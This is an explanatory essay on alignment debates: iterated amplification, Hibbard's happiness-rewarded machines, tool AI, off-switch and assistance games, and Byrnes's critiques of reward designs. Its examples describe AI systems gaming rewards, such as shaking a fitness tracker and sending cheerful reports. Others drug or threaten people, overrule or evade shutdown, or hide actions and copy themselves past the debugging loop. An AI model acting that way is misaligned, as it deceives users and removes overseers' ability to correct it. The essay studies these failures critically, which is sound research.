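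| The AI may do what people want and something harmful as well | Who checks the AI, and how | Informed oversight and reliability | Yes, failure of the one-day workers would now also ruin the oversight |
| Training a million predictors costs far too much | How to find an honest copy | Use other techniques | No, but reliability still needs a technique that works |

Two of these replies establish that the scheme uses imperfect copies and doesn't need a million predictors. The others depend on dividing up difficult thinking, on informed oversight or on reliability, none of which was a solved problem. Even together, the replies don't specify all the scheme's details.

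Christiano called the objections legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of the difficulties, but not with his description of Christiano's current views. He added that nobody was claiming to have finished solving alignment. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd to expect a nearly workable scheme at that stage, and said he couldn't point to any MIRI paper that provided one either. He also recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

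Yudkowsky was right that nobody could describe a version that answered all his objections. But the exchange doesn't establish his much stronger conclusion, that the scheme can't produce a safe and powerful AI unless somebody already has a safe superintelligence. Christiano's plan is to avoid needing a superintelligence at the start by increasing capability in small steps and using the previous AIs to check each new one. To show that no version works, Yudkowsky would have had to show that the steps can't be small enough or that the checks must eventually fail.

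Christiano said he had no clear sense of why Yudkowsky thought the remaining problems were about as hard as solving alignment from scratch. He also pointed out that rival approaches face many of the same problems. That may be a good reason to keep working on the scheme, but it doesn't make the scheme safer.

Yudkowsky did list what would make him interested. The imperfect copies, and copies of whole groups of copies, would have to stay good and together be clever enough to do something that mattered. The developer would need a way to get honest copying out of AIs that nobody could trust. The whole process should slow the AI down by a factor closer to 20 than to a million, and preferably need only about 100 trustworthy people. Christiano's own standard for speed was even stricter. Yudkowsky's list is useful to a proposer because it describes what a joint setting would have to achieve.

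### How much of the question should a person see?

Another open detail, how much of a question the human overseer sees, changes the scheme a great deal. In the version people later called high bandwidth oversight, the overseer spends between 15 minutes and a day looking at as much of the question as possible, while in low bandwidth oversight they only ever see tiny pieces.

The reason for small pieces is security. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a series of messages that make an agent stop cooperating. It might be a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. If one copy falls for it, that copy can pass it on to others. Christiano hopes to break every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. If k₀ is the complexity of the simplest pieces that the scheme needs, and kᴬ is the complexity of the simplest attack on a person,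 the scheme needs

k₀ < kᴬ

A developer could then choose a limit between the two. If k₀ is larger, no limit works, because any piece big enough to be useful is also big enough to be dangerous.

Christiano guessed that a person would probably be safe if they could receive only 10⁸ possible messages, and probably unsafe if they could receive 10³⁰. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ messages are enough to cover every two-word phrase, and 10³⁰ every seven-word phrase. Phrases this short can hardly explain calculus. In principle, a developer could write down a person's response to each of the 10⁸ messages and replace the person with the list.

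This version makes the system harder to manipulate, which helps with Yudkowsky's worry that it might learn to fool its own members. But it greatly strengthens his complaint that nobody sees the whole problem. People can often recognize a cat at a glance without being able to explain how, but not if they see only a few pixels. People would have to work out explicit rules for good reasoning, and the AI would learn those rules instead of learning to think as people do.

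Christiano still thought images could be handled in small pieces. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters disagree about a picture and defend ever simpler claims, until the judge needs to look at only one pixel. He believed the honest debater could win quite easily. He accepted that the system would translate worse than someone who sees whole sentences, but thought it could learn to use information from human translators safely. Another researcher doubted that low-bandwidth oversight could compete with ordinary AI.

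High bandwidth oversight is easier to picture and seems more capable, while Christiano thought low bandwidth oversight was more likely to be secure. People judging iterated amplification can easily credit it with both advantages, but no version has both.

### What the experiments tested

In October 2018, Christiano and colleagues published an experiment on five toy tasks. In one, the AI gets a list that matches each of 64 items to another item, and must work out which item it reaches after following the list up to 63 times. To find the result of 32 steps, it can ask where 16 steps lead, and then where another 16 steps lead from there.

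The AI learned all five tasks almost as quickly as an AI that trained directly on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It used 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split up questions, depending on the task, while learning directly from answers took tens of millions of examples.

This result is some evidence against one of Yudkowsky's objections. Christiano had compared amplification to AlphaGo, a Go program that repeatedly learns from an improved version of its own play. Yudkowsky answered that AlphaGo can check who won the game, whereas amplification has no outside score to correct it. The experiment shows that an AI can sometimes improve steadily without an outside score. But a hand-written program played the part of H, and it always knew a sound way to split the question. Christiano and colleagues say that the results give no evidence about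 whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. So the experiment doesn't answer the challenge about one-day workers, and it didn't test for hidden extras.

The experiment also trained the AI to copy the group's answers. The paper predicted that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from the group and train the AI to maximize it. That could bring back the danger of an AI that learns to win approval, which copying was supposed to avoid. Ought, which studied how people could divide up difficult questions, later made a similar change, from dividing the work of answering to dividing the work of evaluating answers. Evaluations suit reward training better than copying.

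A more recent experiment, *EnsemW2S* (2024), tested a related idea by combining several weak language models, trained only on human-level examples, to supervise a stronger one. The stronger model improved, including on kinds of data that it hadn't trained on. This supports the hope that a group of weak supervisors can teach more than one of them could alone. But the method doesn't split questions into smaller ones, so the result is little evidence about whether a group can understand something that none of its members can.

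### Christiano's later verdict

In a comment under *My research methodology*, Christiano said he didn't think iterated amplification had ever reached a point where he couldn't tell a story about how it might fail. It may have come closest while he was writing his post on ALBA, but he basically had such a story by the time he finished. Until mid-2017 he still thought that something like the scheme might work without too many big changes.

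This eases Yudkowsky's worry that he had attacked a straw version. He may have misunderstood some of Christiano's beliefs, and the million predictors were never essential. But Christiano's notes contained no overlooked version that answered every objection.

Christiano didn't abandon the idea. Answering the question *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* some time after March 2021, he called it a plausible way to train AI systems that outperform people. But he said it was still "not really fleshed out" and all its versions were unsatisfactory in some way, so he described it as a research direction rather than an algorithm.

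By then he also thought there were limits to what the trained AI could do, partly because an AI may learn facts about the world that no team of helpers can access. He had written about some of these problems before 2018, but it hadn't been clear whether they required small adjustments or a fundamentally different algorithm. These problems led him to imitative generalization, which he considered closely related to iterated amplification, but he soon found that it didn't handle every case either.

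## When is a critic attacking a version nobody proposed?

Yudkowsky worried that he might be attacking a straw version of iterated amplification, meaning one that the proposer neither stated nor would accept, and that is weaker than versions the description allows. Critics can easily build a straw version by accident, because a scheme with open details can't fail until somebody fills them in. Proposers can also too easily accuse critics of doing this, since any version that fails looks like a bad choice afterwards. The best place to start when judging such an accusation is what the proposer wrote.

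### Machines rewarded by human happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made his proposal in a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He didn't want to control machines with laws, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could look for loopholes as a lawyer does. He wanted machines to love people, and he described how to build them:

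1. Build "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Hard-wire what these machines have learned into more complex intelligent machines, as their innate emotional values.
3. The complex machines are then "positively reinforced when we are happy and negatively reinforced when we are unhappy".

The machines could also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and treat the predictions as values. Hibbard warned against reducing everything to one number, such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He preferred the model of a mother who values each of her children.

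Yudkowsky attacked an early form of the idea on a mailing list in 2003. He said that the machine could satisfy its values with a euphoric drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins, and that it would seem to work until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard replied on 30 May that an intelligent mind would learn to connect happiness with family, freedom and a meaningful job, and unhappiness with things like drug addiction. He added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice matters to him, but he has never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

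In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008). In it he quoted Hibbard's column and then told a story about the US Army, in which researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. They photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network learns to detect clouds. Yudkowsky never found the origin of this story, and it may be a legend. He then asked whether Hibbard's machine would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

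In an email of 5 June 2006, part of a public thread called *Two draft papers*, Hibbard objected that he had never proposed the Army's kind of network. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they can also build a recognizer that reads faces better than people do and isn't fooled by a smiley. "You should not assume such a poor implementation of my idea", he wrote. He also asked Yudkowsky to criticize his newer work. A 2004 paper of his had replaced the hard-wired recognizer with one that keeps learning what happiness is, guided by people's agreement.

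Yudkowsky replied the next day that Hibbard hadn't shown any algorithm without the problem. If a proposer may always appeal to a better implementation, Yudkowsky could claim that safe AI requires only a computer program and treat the choice of program as an implementation issue. He said the tank story illustrated a general problem with learning from labelled examples, not a problem with one network.

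### Telling things apart and sorting them correctly

In an email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky explains the general problem with a small example. People train an AI on 15 pictures, labeling three smiles "plus" and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car "minus". The AI later meets 18 new things, including two human smiles and three molecular smileys. It can easily tell the smiles from the smileys because they look different, but it also has to decide which of them count as "plus". "Human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all 15 labels. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to sort the 18 new things into "plus" and "minus", and the old labels are logically compatible with all of them.

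Hibbard accepted that "classify" was a better word than "recognize", but he rejected Yudkowsky's conclusion. In his answer of 15 June, he pointed out that people also learn from examples, and nearly all of them agree that a molecular smiley isn't a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if its reward for learning categories was human agreement. This is reasonable, because Yudkowsky's example shows only that the labels are consistent with a bad rule, not that the AI will choose one.

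In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard also accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a smiley from a face. This would be a contradiction if one intelligence did both jobs. In the 2001 column, however, simple machines do the learning, and somebody then hard-wires the result into a complex machine as its reward. The complex machine could know that people don't count a smiley as a happy person and still be rewarded for producing one, just as a person can know that saccharin isn't sugar and still enjoy the sweetness.

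Yudkowsky's version takes the words "relatively simple" and "hard-wire" in Hibbard's column literally, so it doesn't distort the column. Hibbard was entitled to improve on what he wrote by adding a superhuman recognizer, but a reader in 2001 couldn't have known about it.

Hibbard noted that engineers can train even a simple network to tell smileys from human faces, so a developer who read Yudkowsky's chapter could add some smileys to the training pictures and label them "minus". That would remove the smiley counterexample, but not the mannequins or anything else nobody thought to label. Yudkowsky later called the underlying mistake the fallacy of magical categories, which means using a simple word like "happy" as if it carried all the judgment people bring to it.

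### Hibbard's stronger version

Hibbard's email of 7 June offers a list of six features that he wanted any fair example to include:

- The machine recognizes people and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning this as people change.
- It gives dead people the lowest possible happiness score, so that it gains nothing by killing unhappy people.
- It combines people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason just to change the number of people.
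- It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness.
- It models what makes each person happy in the long term.
- It models how people affect each other's happiness.

He added that if Yudkowsky could break only a weaker version, this would show only that Yudkowsky needed a weaker version to make his case. This is generally a good rule, and it would be unfair to attack a version that kills unhappy people when the proposer has explicitly ruled out killing them.

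But Yudkowsky dismissed the whole list as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". Most of the features concern how to add up happiness once the machine has found it, which doesn't help if the machine counts the wrong things as happy people. Accurate recognition would help, but a proposer can't repair a scheme just by requiring the machine to get the answer right.

The 2004 version is a better test because it changes the mechanism, so that human agreement teaches the machine what happiness is. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could fill the world with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", since a speaker might count as human agreement just as a smiley might count as a smile. If he's right, the scheme still fails after the change Hibbard asked for. But Hibbard's reply about human consensus applies here too, and neither man had an experiment to settle the dispute.

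Yudkowsky still kept the 2001 quotation because, he said, no paragraph in the 2004 paper would make as much sense to an outside reader. He offered to add a footnote about the change and a link to Hibbard's rebuttal. He had picked Hibbard because he wanted a published statement, and thought it unfair to hold people to emails they had written in thirty minutes. These are decent reasons for quoting an old version, but they would be better if the chapter had also shown the new version failing, which would have taken one sentence about the speakers.

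Hibbard eventually described a different failure in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), where he wrote that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He also applied this criticism to the later forms of the idea, credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem, and called the argument about smileys moot.

The 2012 failure is quite close to the drug that Yudkowsky mentioned in 2003. A drugged person is a real person and may really be smiling, so the example works even if the recognizer is excellent. One reader of the later debate also suggested drugs, and thought an AI drugging the water supply would have been far more plausible than smileys. Yudkowsky had a counterexample to a stronger version of the scheme, but spent years defending a counterexample open to the reply "a clever machine wouldn't be fooled".

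### Tool AI

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). One of his complaints was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reprints the passage. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who doesn't like the route can ignore it or change the settings.

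A tool and an agent both begin by using the data they have to calculate which action would do best on some measure. The agent's next instruction is "Execute Action A", while the tool's is to "Summarize this calculation in a user-friendly manner", including what the action would lead to and what the alternatives are. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out.

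He also distinguished tools from "oracles", which people had already discussed. He understood an oracle as either a dangerous AI locked in a box or an AI carefully designed to want to answer helpfully. A tool isn't locked up and doesn't want anything. It may misunderstand a question, but it has no reason to trick anyone.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky renamed Karnofsky's suggestion a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". He was trying to be precise, but Karnofsky had just written a paragraph distinguishing tools from oracles.

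The reply examines a short program that Karnofsky had written in a discussion with Jaan Tallinn, an investor who supported the institute. In words, it does this:

1. Work out what the user wants and turn it into a way of scoring outcomes.
2. Take each possible action, predict its outcome from a fixed set of data, and score the outcome.
3. Keep the action with the best score.
4. Report that action, with predictions for its various parts, through an interface like Google Maps.

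Yudkowsky counted four parts that nobody knew how to build: one that understands what the user wants, one that predicts, one that searches for plans without trying every possible action, and one that explains. He called them "magical", meaning only that Karnofsky hadn't said how they work.

Most of Yudkowsky's attack concerns how the tool would explain its recommendations. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of moves. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people can't verify on their own that the protein will fold as predicted. After a dozen answers like this, the user will ask for plans that people can understand. Somebody then has to specify what counts as understanding, and Yudkowsky suggests that the machine would end up choosing explanations by their predicted effect on the user's beliefs.

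He borrows an example from a commenter in which a patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that death is certain and will come soon. It predicts that the patient will give up and commit suicide, so the disease will be gone at no cost.

Karnofsky's text excludes a machine that picks its words for their effects, because such a machine is maximizing something, and he says explicitly that neither of the tool's two instructions tells it to maximize anything. Some readers complained that Yudkowsky had attacked only a small part of the large space of possible AIs Karnofsky had pointed to, and another reader asked how they knew that part was small.

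The program is less clear than the text. A commenter on Karnofsky's passage noticed that the prediction in step 2 could mean either of two things:

- what will happen if people carry out this action
- what will happen if the program outputs this action

Under the upper reading, the machine might recommend something terrible, such as killing the patient to end the disease, but the patient would see the plan and refuse it. Under the lower reading, the machine scores its own words by what the patient does after reading them, so a lie can get the highest score. Karnofsky's description fits the upper reading, while the suicide example needs the lower one. The same line of the program allows both readings.

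Yudkowsky could reasonably answer that if a tool with a plain display is useless for the problems people care about, they will have to build the kind that chooses its explanations. His attack would then be fair even though Karnofsky had rejected that version, because it would be the only one worth having. But somebody has to show that the plain tool is useless, and the examples don't quite show that. Yudkowsky describes how it took 30 years to produce a program that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, yet anyone can check one of its solutions by making the moves. Many plans are much easier to check than to find. A plain tool could be very useful for those, but much less useful for the cancer cure.

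Another commenter made an objection that doesn't depend on which version of the proposal is meant: once somebody has a powerful tool, they can easily turn it into an agent by replacing the last instruction. Karnofsky had heard a similar objection, that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do this would probably also ignore theories about making agents safe. That may be true, but tools still wouldn't solve the problem of reckless people.

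The parties also disagreed about what was in dispute. Karnofsky mainly argued that the institute should have discussed tools. Yudkowsky replied that eminent researchers had proposed many other "obvious" solutions and that nobody could answer them all in advance. This is a fair defence against a charge of negligence, but it doesn't show whether tools are safe. Nor would showing that tools are dangerous prove that the institute had been right to ignore them.

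### Assistance games and the off switch

Assistance games describe how a machine could help somebody without knowing at the start what they want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a robot play a game in which both get rewards based on what the person wants. At first only the person knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it from them. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), the same researchers argued that a robot unsure of its goal can have a reason to let people switch it off.

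Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. It has three options:

- If it acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it defers to a person who knows the answer, the person allows the action when it is good and presses the off switch when it is bad. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

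Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because the person prevents a 40% chance of losing 10, so nobody has to force the robot to leave the switch alone.

But the advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
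| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, it expects the person to allow it, so deferring adds nothing. The action could really be worth −10, and the person could be reaching for the switch, but the robot would conclude that the person has made a mistake. Even a tiny disadvantage to waiting would then make it act.

People also make mistakes, which matters before the robot reaches certainty. If the person gives the wrong instruction with probability e, and the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, deferring is worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10. Deferring is better than acting only if

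e < 1 − p

A robot that is 60% sure it is right should defer to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, but one that is 99% sure should overrule a person who errs 2% of the time.

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) criticizes assistance games by describing scenarios in which programmers make errors in the set of goals that the machine considers possible. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and an incorrigible machine resists correction.) These errors remove the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues for machines that would obey under weaker assumptions, for instance if programmers had correctly built one small, verifiable module.

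Yudkowsky calls a related difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain machine has a reason to listen to people, but it has a stronger reason to study them until it knows what it needs. Once it has learned all it can, it has "fully updated" and has no further reason to defer. In the table, learning moves the machine from the top row towards the bottom.

A machine that disregards attempts to switch it off is harmless if it has learned the right thing, because it will then do what people want anyway. It can be harmful if it learns from people in the wrong way. For example, a machine that assumes people always do what is best for them might watch smokers and conclude that they want to get lung disease. More observation would make it more confident in this mistake, and if somebody tried to switch it off, it could dismiss the attempt as someone pressing the wrong button.

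Scott Alexander brought the dispute to a wider audience in his 2022 essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. CHAI is Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where much of this research takes place.

A defender can reply that assistance games are a framework, not a finished algorithm. The 2016 paper defines the problem formally but doesn't specify what goals the machine should consider or how it should interpret people's behaviour. On this view, a critic who fills in a narrow set of goals has chosen a bad setting, and a better designer would let the machine consider many more. This reply defends the framework as a way of describing the problem, but not the claim that an uncertain machine will let people switch it off, because that claim depends on the settings the framework leaves open.

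Carey's version is fair, even though nobody proposed programming the machine with errors, because somebody trying to build the good version could build his by accident. Programmers can't correct an error they don't notice, and nobody has a complete list of human goals to check the machine against. Carey's may still look like the clearest straw version of the three, but the same could be said of the missing minus sign in the 2019 paper on human feedback, which any competent programmer would correct once they noticed it.

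Later work has filled in some of the open details. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. It finds that even a machine helping a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid being switched off, because it has information the person lacks. Stuart Russell, the best-known advocate of assistance games, co-wrote the paper, so this version is unlikely to have been designed to make the idea fail. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) supplies an algorithm that helps people build things in the video game Minecraft. Critics can examine this definite version, though a building assistant in a game has little occasion to resist its off switch.

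### Four tests of a fair version

These disputes suggest four questions to ask about a version that a critic has broken.

A critic can fairly attack a version that the text implies. Hibbard's column implies a simple recognizer that somebody fixes in place, so Yudkowsky could fairly attack one. Karnofsky's text rules out a machine that chooses its explanations for the effects they will have. A critic who attacks such a machine should say so and explain why the version in the text would turn into one.

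One test is whether the proposer would accept the version being attacked. A critic can often ask, as Yudkowsky did by circulating his draft. But the proposer's answer can't settle the matter, because nobody accepts a version after being shown that it would destroy the world. Yudkowsky complained that when he showed designers how their designs fail, most of them said "that's not what I meant". He preferred to explain the failure to a neutral judge. The proposer's answer is more useful if the critic gets it before presenting the counterexample. A critic may still attack a version the proposer would reject if the proposer couldn't tell in practice that they had built it.

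If adding one sentence to a scheme would remove the failure, the critic should add it and assess the stronger version. Labelling smileys as "not happy" is a repair of this kind. "The machine classifies everything as people do" is just as short, but it isn't a repair because it describes success without saying how to achieve it.

**Does the failure survive the change the proposer asks for?** Yudkowsky checked this when he replaced the smileys with speakers that chirp approval.

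| Attack | Text implies it | Proposer accepts it | Stronger version as easy to state | Failure survives the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smileys satisfy Hibbard's machine | Yes for the fixed recognizer, no for the smileys | No | Yes, add smileys to the training pictures | Disputed for lookalikes; Hibbard later conceded that the machine would modify people |
| A tool misleads its user | No | No | Yes, use a plain display | Only where a plain display is useless |
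| A wrongly certain robot ignores the off switch | No, the framework leaves its beliefs open | No | Yes, let it consider more goals | Yes, if the wider set still leaves out the right goal or the robot misreads people |

The proposer rejects the broken version in every row, so that rejection alone can't settle much. Whether the failure survives the proposer's own repair matters most. If it does, it hardly matters whether the original version was fair, because the critic can drop it and attack the repaired one. The proposer is right to call the original a straw version if the text excluded it, a stronger version was just as easy to state, and the repair removes the failure.

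## Should a proposer have to write pseudocode?

The dispute over Karnofsky's tool was partly about one ambiguous line of a program. Arguments about what a proposer meant would be shorter if every scheme came with precise pseudocode. Some critics go further and think a proposer who can't write pseudocode doesn't have a scheme yet.

A commenter on Christiano's *My research methodology*, apparently Yudkowsky, demanded roughly this level of detail from proposers. Christiano had described an AI that deceives people and resists correction as an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". The commenter replied that this happens by default with every simple scheme that anyone can currently explain to an ordinary engineer in "concrete enough detail that they could go write a skeleton of the code". The commenter suspected that Christiano was counting on technology nobody had invented.

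Christiano reworded the phrase but stood by the idea. He argued that if opening a zip file makes a computer record everything its owner types and send it to a stranger, that is a strange failure, which programmers should be able to prevent by writing the software properly. He agreed that it can still be the result when nobody takes precautions. He didn't offer any code. He guessed that the prospect of new alignment technology reduced the total risk by 25–50%, and said that more of the disagreement came from his belief that people could get by with improvised methods until early AI systems had changed the situation.

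*Unbounded analysis*, a page written for the website Arbital, sets out an older version of the demand that lets the proposer assume a computer too large to exist. For chess, such a computer could try every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then pick the move that guarantees the best result. No real computer could finish the search, but the program makes it clear what perfect play means. A person who can't write even an impossibly slow program is confused about the problem, as the writer Edgar Allan Poe would have been if he had tried to program chess without the idea of a search tree. According to the page, nobody knows how to write a program that would be a nice AI, however large the computer.

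A proposer with a working scheme could easily pass this test, because a program that works on a small computer also works on an enormous one. The test mainly stops proposers from dismissing missing details as questions of efficiency, so they have to say what the AI should aim for. But some missing details have nothing to do with computers. Unlimited computing power wouldn't, for instance, give the judges in the 10,000-hour example any more hours.

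### LeCun's intrinsic cost

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, has made a similar demand of some well-known AI scientists. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he criticizes a design by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The design includes an "intrinsic cost module", a fixed part of the program that calculates the machine's discomfort at each moment. The machine tries to keep this discomfort low over the long run.

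LeCun suggests that the module could make the machine feel pain, hunger and curiosity. The machine might also enjoy people's company and praise, feel good when people nearby are joyful, and dislike their pain. He doesn't give pseudocode for any of this.

Byrnes thinks that hunger, pain and curiosity would make the machine harder to control. A robot that dislikes a low battery, and knows that people may refuse to charge it, has a reason to find a power supply they can't cut off. Removing hunger from the list wouldn't help much, because a machine that only wants to design a better solar cell also has a reason to stay switched on. And a machine without curiosity may not learn enough to be useful.

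That leaves the kinder feelings to keep the machine friendly. LeCun describes them in a few sentence fragments, so Byrnes had to guess how somebody would build them:

1. Record video from the robot's cameras while it flails around.
2. Pay people to rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: is the robot interacting with people, are people nearby joyful, is the robot in company, is somebody praising it, and is somebody in pain?
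3. Combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against the robot.
4. Train a network to predict the score, freeze it, and put it in the module.

Byrnes then describes a robot that straps people to beds and keeps giving them morphine and heroin, making them so delirious that they constantly thank it. The robot could get the highest scores on the four pleasant questions and the lowest score for pain. An ordinary family dinner would score worse because few families would praise the robot throughout the meal. Yudkowsky had used much the same example against Hibbard.

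Another of Byrnes's robots edits films of happy people. It discovers that certain strange textures fool the frozen network into giving a film an extremely high score, and it wants to watch that film forever. This could become dangerous if somebody tried to turn the film off, because the robot might resist.

Byrnes expected LeCun to reply that this wasn't what he meant, and invited him to explain what he did mean. A commenter thought Byrnes had some details wrong, because the module takes its input from the machine's internal model of the world, not raw video. Byrnes had thought of this but hadn't wanted to cover every possible interpretation. He agreed that the change might make the network somewhat harder to fool. But people would then have to label internal states they may not understand, and those states would keep changing as the machine learned while the module stayed fixed.

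A few lines of pseudocode from LeCun would have settled what the module takes as input. They would have made less difference to the heroin example, because the people on the drip may well look joyful in the machine's internal model too. So Byrnes could make his best objection from the list of feelings alone.

A defender can also say that LeCun wrote a vision paper, that he published it to get comments, and that every other part of the design is just as sketchy. Byrnes answers with an imaginary plan to breed a new intelligent species, in which only a few vague sentences address whether the species will care about people. He would want all other work on the plan to stop until somebody had solved that part. Solving it may be impossible, or may take longer than everything else, and people would then know how to make a dangerous species before they knew how to make a friendly one. This is a good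 reason to change the order of the research, but not much of a reason to expect finished code in a vision paper.

### A reward for getting fit

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) is a book chapter by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it according to what its actions achieve. They propose basing the rewards on real-world measurements, such as profits, exam results or energy consumption. A neural network would choose and combine the measurements that suit the user's goal. If the user wants to get fitter, for example, the reward could depend on their heart rate, sleep and steps.

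In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes urges them to write pseudocode for the reward function and think carefully about its consequences. Here is an invented version for an AI that coaches one person with a fitness tracker:

```
tracker_score(day) = steps / 1000
                   + 2 × hours_asleep      (count at most 8 hours)
                   − resting_pulse / 10
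```

A day with 10,000 steps, 8 hours of sleep and a resting pulse of 60 scores 10 + 16 − 6 = 20.

Byrnes points out that the AI could take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. If the tracker then counts two steps a second for 16 hours, and the user wears it only at night, the day's total is 115,200 steps and its score is about 125.

The programmer can fix this by counting at most 10,000 steps. The shaker then earns 20, which is as much as a good honest day and more than a day when the user stays on the sofa. The AI might also drug the user to get the full eight hours of sleep, or threaten to kill them unless they do endless cardio. The programmer can add penalties for sedatives and threats, but each penalty needs a way to detect the offence, which the AI may also be able to interfere with. When the programmer blocks one bad plan, the AI moves to the closest one that is still open.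 Byrnes refers to a 2016 essay on this problem called *Nearest unblocked strategy*.

People nevertheless get good results today by patching problems case by case. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop", in which programmers train the AI, see what it does, and if that is wrong, switch it off, change something and try again. In the game Coast Runners, an AI scored points by steering its boat in circles. A programmer could deal with this by giving points for passing markers along the course.

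The loop works as long as the programmer notices the failure and can still switch the AI off. Byrnes argues that an AI good enough at planning will plan around the programmer as it would any other obstacle, just as a person packs lunch because the cafeteria may be closed. It may hide what it is doing or copy itself to another computer. The programmer then has no chance to write the next patch, even if it would have been easy.

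### Adding the user's feedback

Silver and Sutton don't want to rely on the tracker alone. They suggest that users could say how satisfied they are, and that the reward function could adapt to what they say. In the invented example, the user could rate each day from −1 to +1:

```
reward(day) = tracker_score(day) + 20 × rating
```

The limit on steps improves the scheme. A user who finds the tracker in the paint shaker now gives a rating of −1, so the day scores 20 − 20 = 0. A good honest day with a delighted user scores 20 + 20 = 40.

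But most days aren't that good. Suppose the user often skips the walk, so honest coaching averages only 30. If the AI secretly uses the shaker and sends the user a cheerful report, it gets 40 when the user believes the report and 0 when they find out. If the probability of being found out is q, using the shaker averages 40(1 − q), which is more than 30 whenever q is below 25%.

Byrnes explains the difficulty in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) by comparing a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The upper line of a programmer's wish list would contain only the penalty for lying, but the code can deliver only the penalty for getting caught, because it can't react to a lie that nobody detects. Better monitoring raises q and makes the shaker less attractive, but it doesn't help if the AI can force the user to give a good rating, a possibility Byrnes also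 raises.

Silver discussed a similar problem on a podcast, using the well-known example of an AI that is told to make paperclips and covers the world with them. He suggested that an AI whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and start to optimize something else. He didn't claim to have the answers and thought an enormous amount of research remained. Byrnes replied that an AI rewarded for signs of happiness could force or modify people to produce more of them. He also asked what code would give an AI the goal of human well-being, and offered to break whatever Silver wrote down.

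### Letting a second program choose the reward

Byrnes expected Silver and Sutton to answer that they had proposed something more sophisticated. Their chapter describes a system with two levels, in which the top level optimizes the user's feedback and the lower level optimizes measurements from the world. Byrnes found the description a bit vague, so he filled in the details and warned that he might have them wrong. In his version, the user has two big buttons marked "good" and "bad". A small learning program uses the button presses to decide how much each of 100 measurements should count:

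```
repeat:
    weights = choose_weights(all button presses so far)
    reward  = weights[1] × signal[1] + ... + weights[100] × signal[100]
    train the AI to get more reward
```

The signals might include the user's body mass index, a company's profits and Facebook likes. If the user presses "bad" after finding the paint shaker, the small program can give less weight to steps and more to body mass index. The AI then has less reason to shake the tracker and more reason to tamper with the bathroom scales.

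Byrnes calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit". He argues that if every choice of weights makes the AI dangerous, it doesn't matter how cleverly the small program chooses them. This argument would work for any method of choosing, so Silver and Sutton couldn't answer it by saying that Byrnes had imagined a bad method.

It depends on the word "every", though. Even if each weight had only ten possible values, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, and Byrnes discusses a handful of rewards. His offer to break whatever anyone writes down shows confidence, but it isn't a proof. The examples do suggest a general reason: a measurement is never quite the same thing as what the user wants, so an AI can raise the measurement without helping the user. That applies to any combination in which at least one measurement counts. (If none of them counts, the AI has no reason to cheat and no reason to do anything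 else either.)

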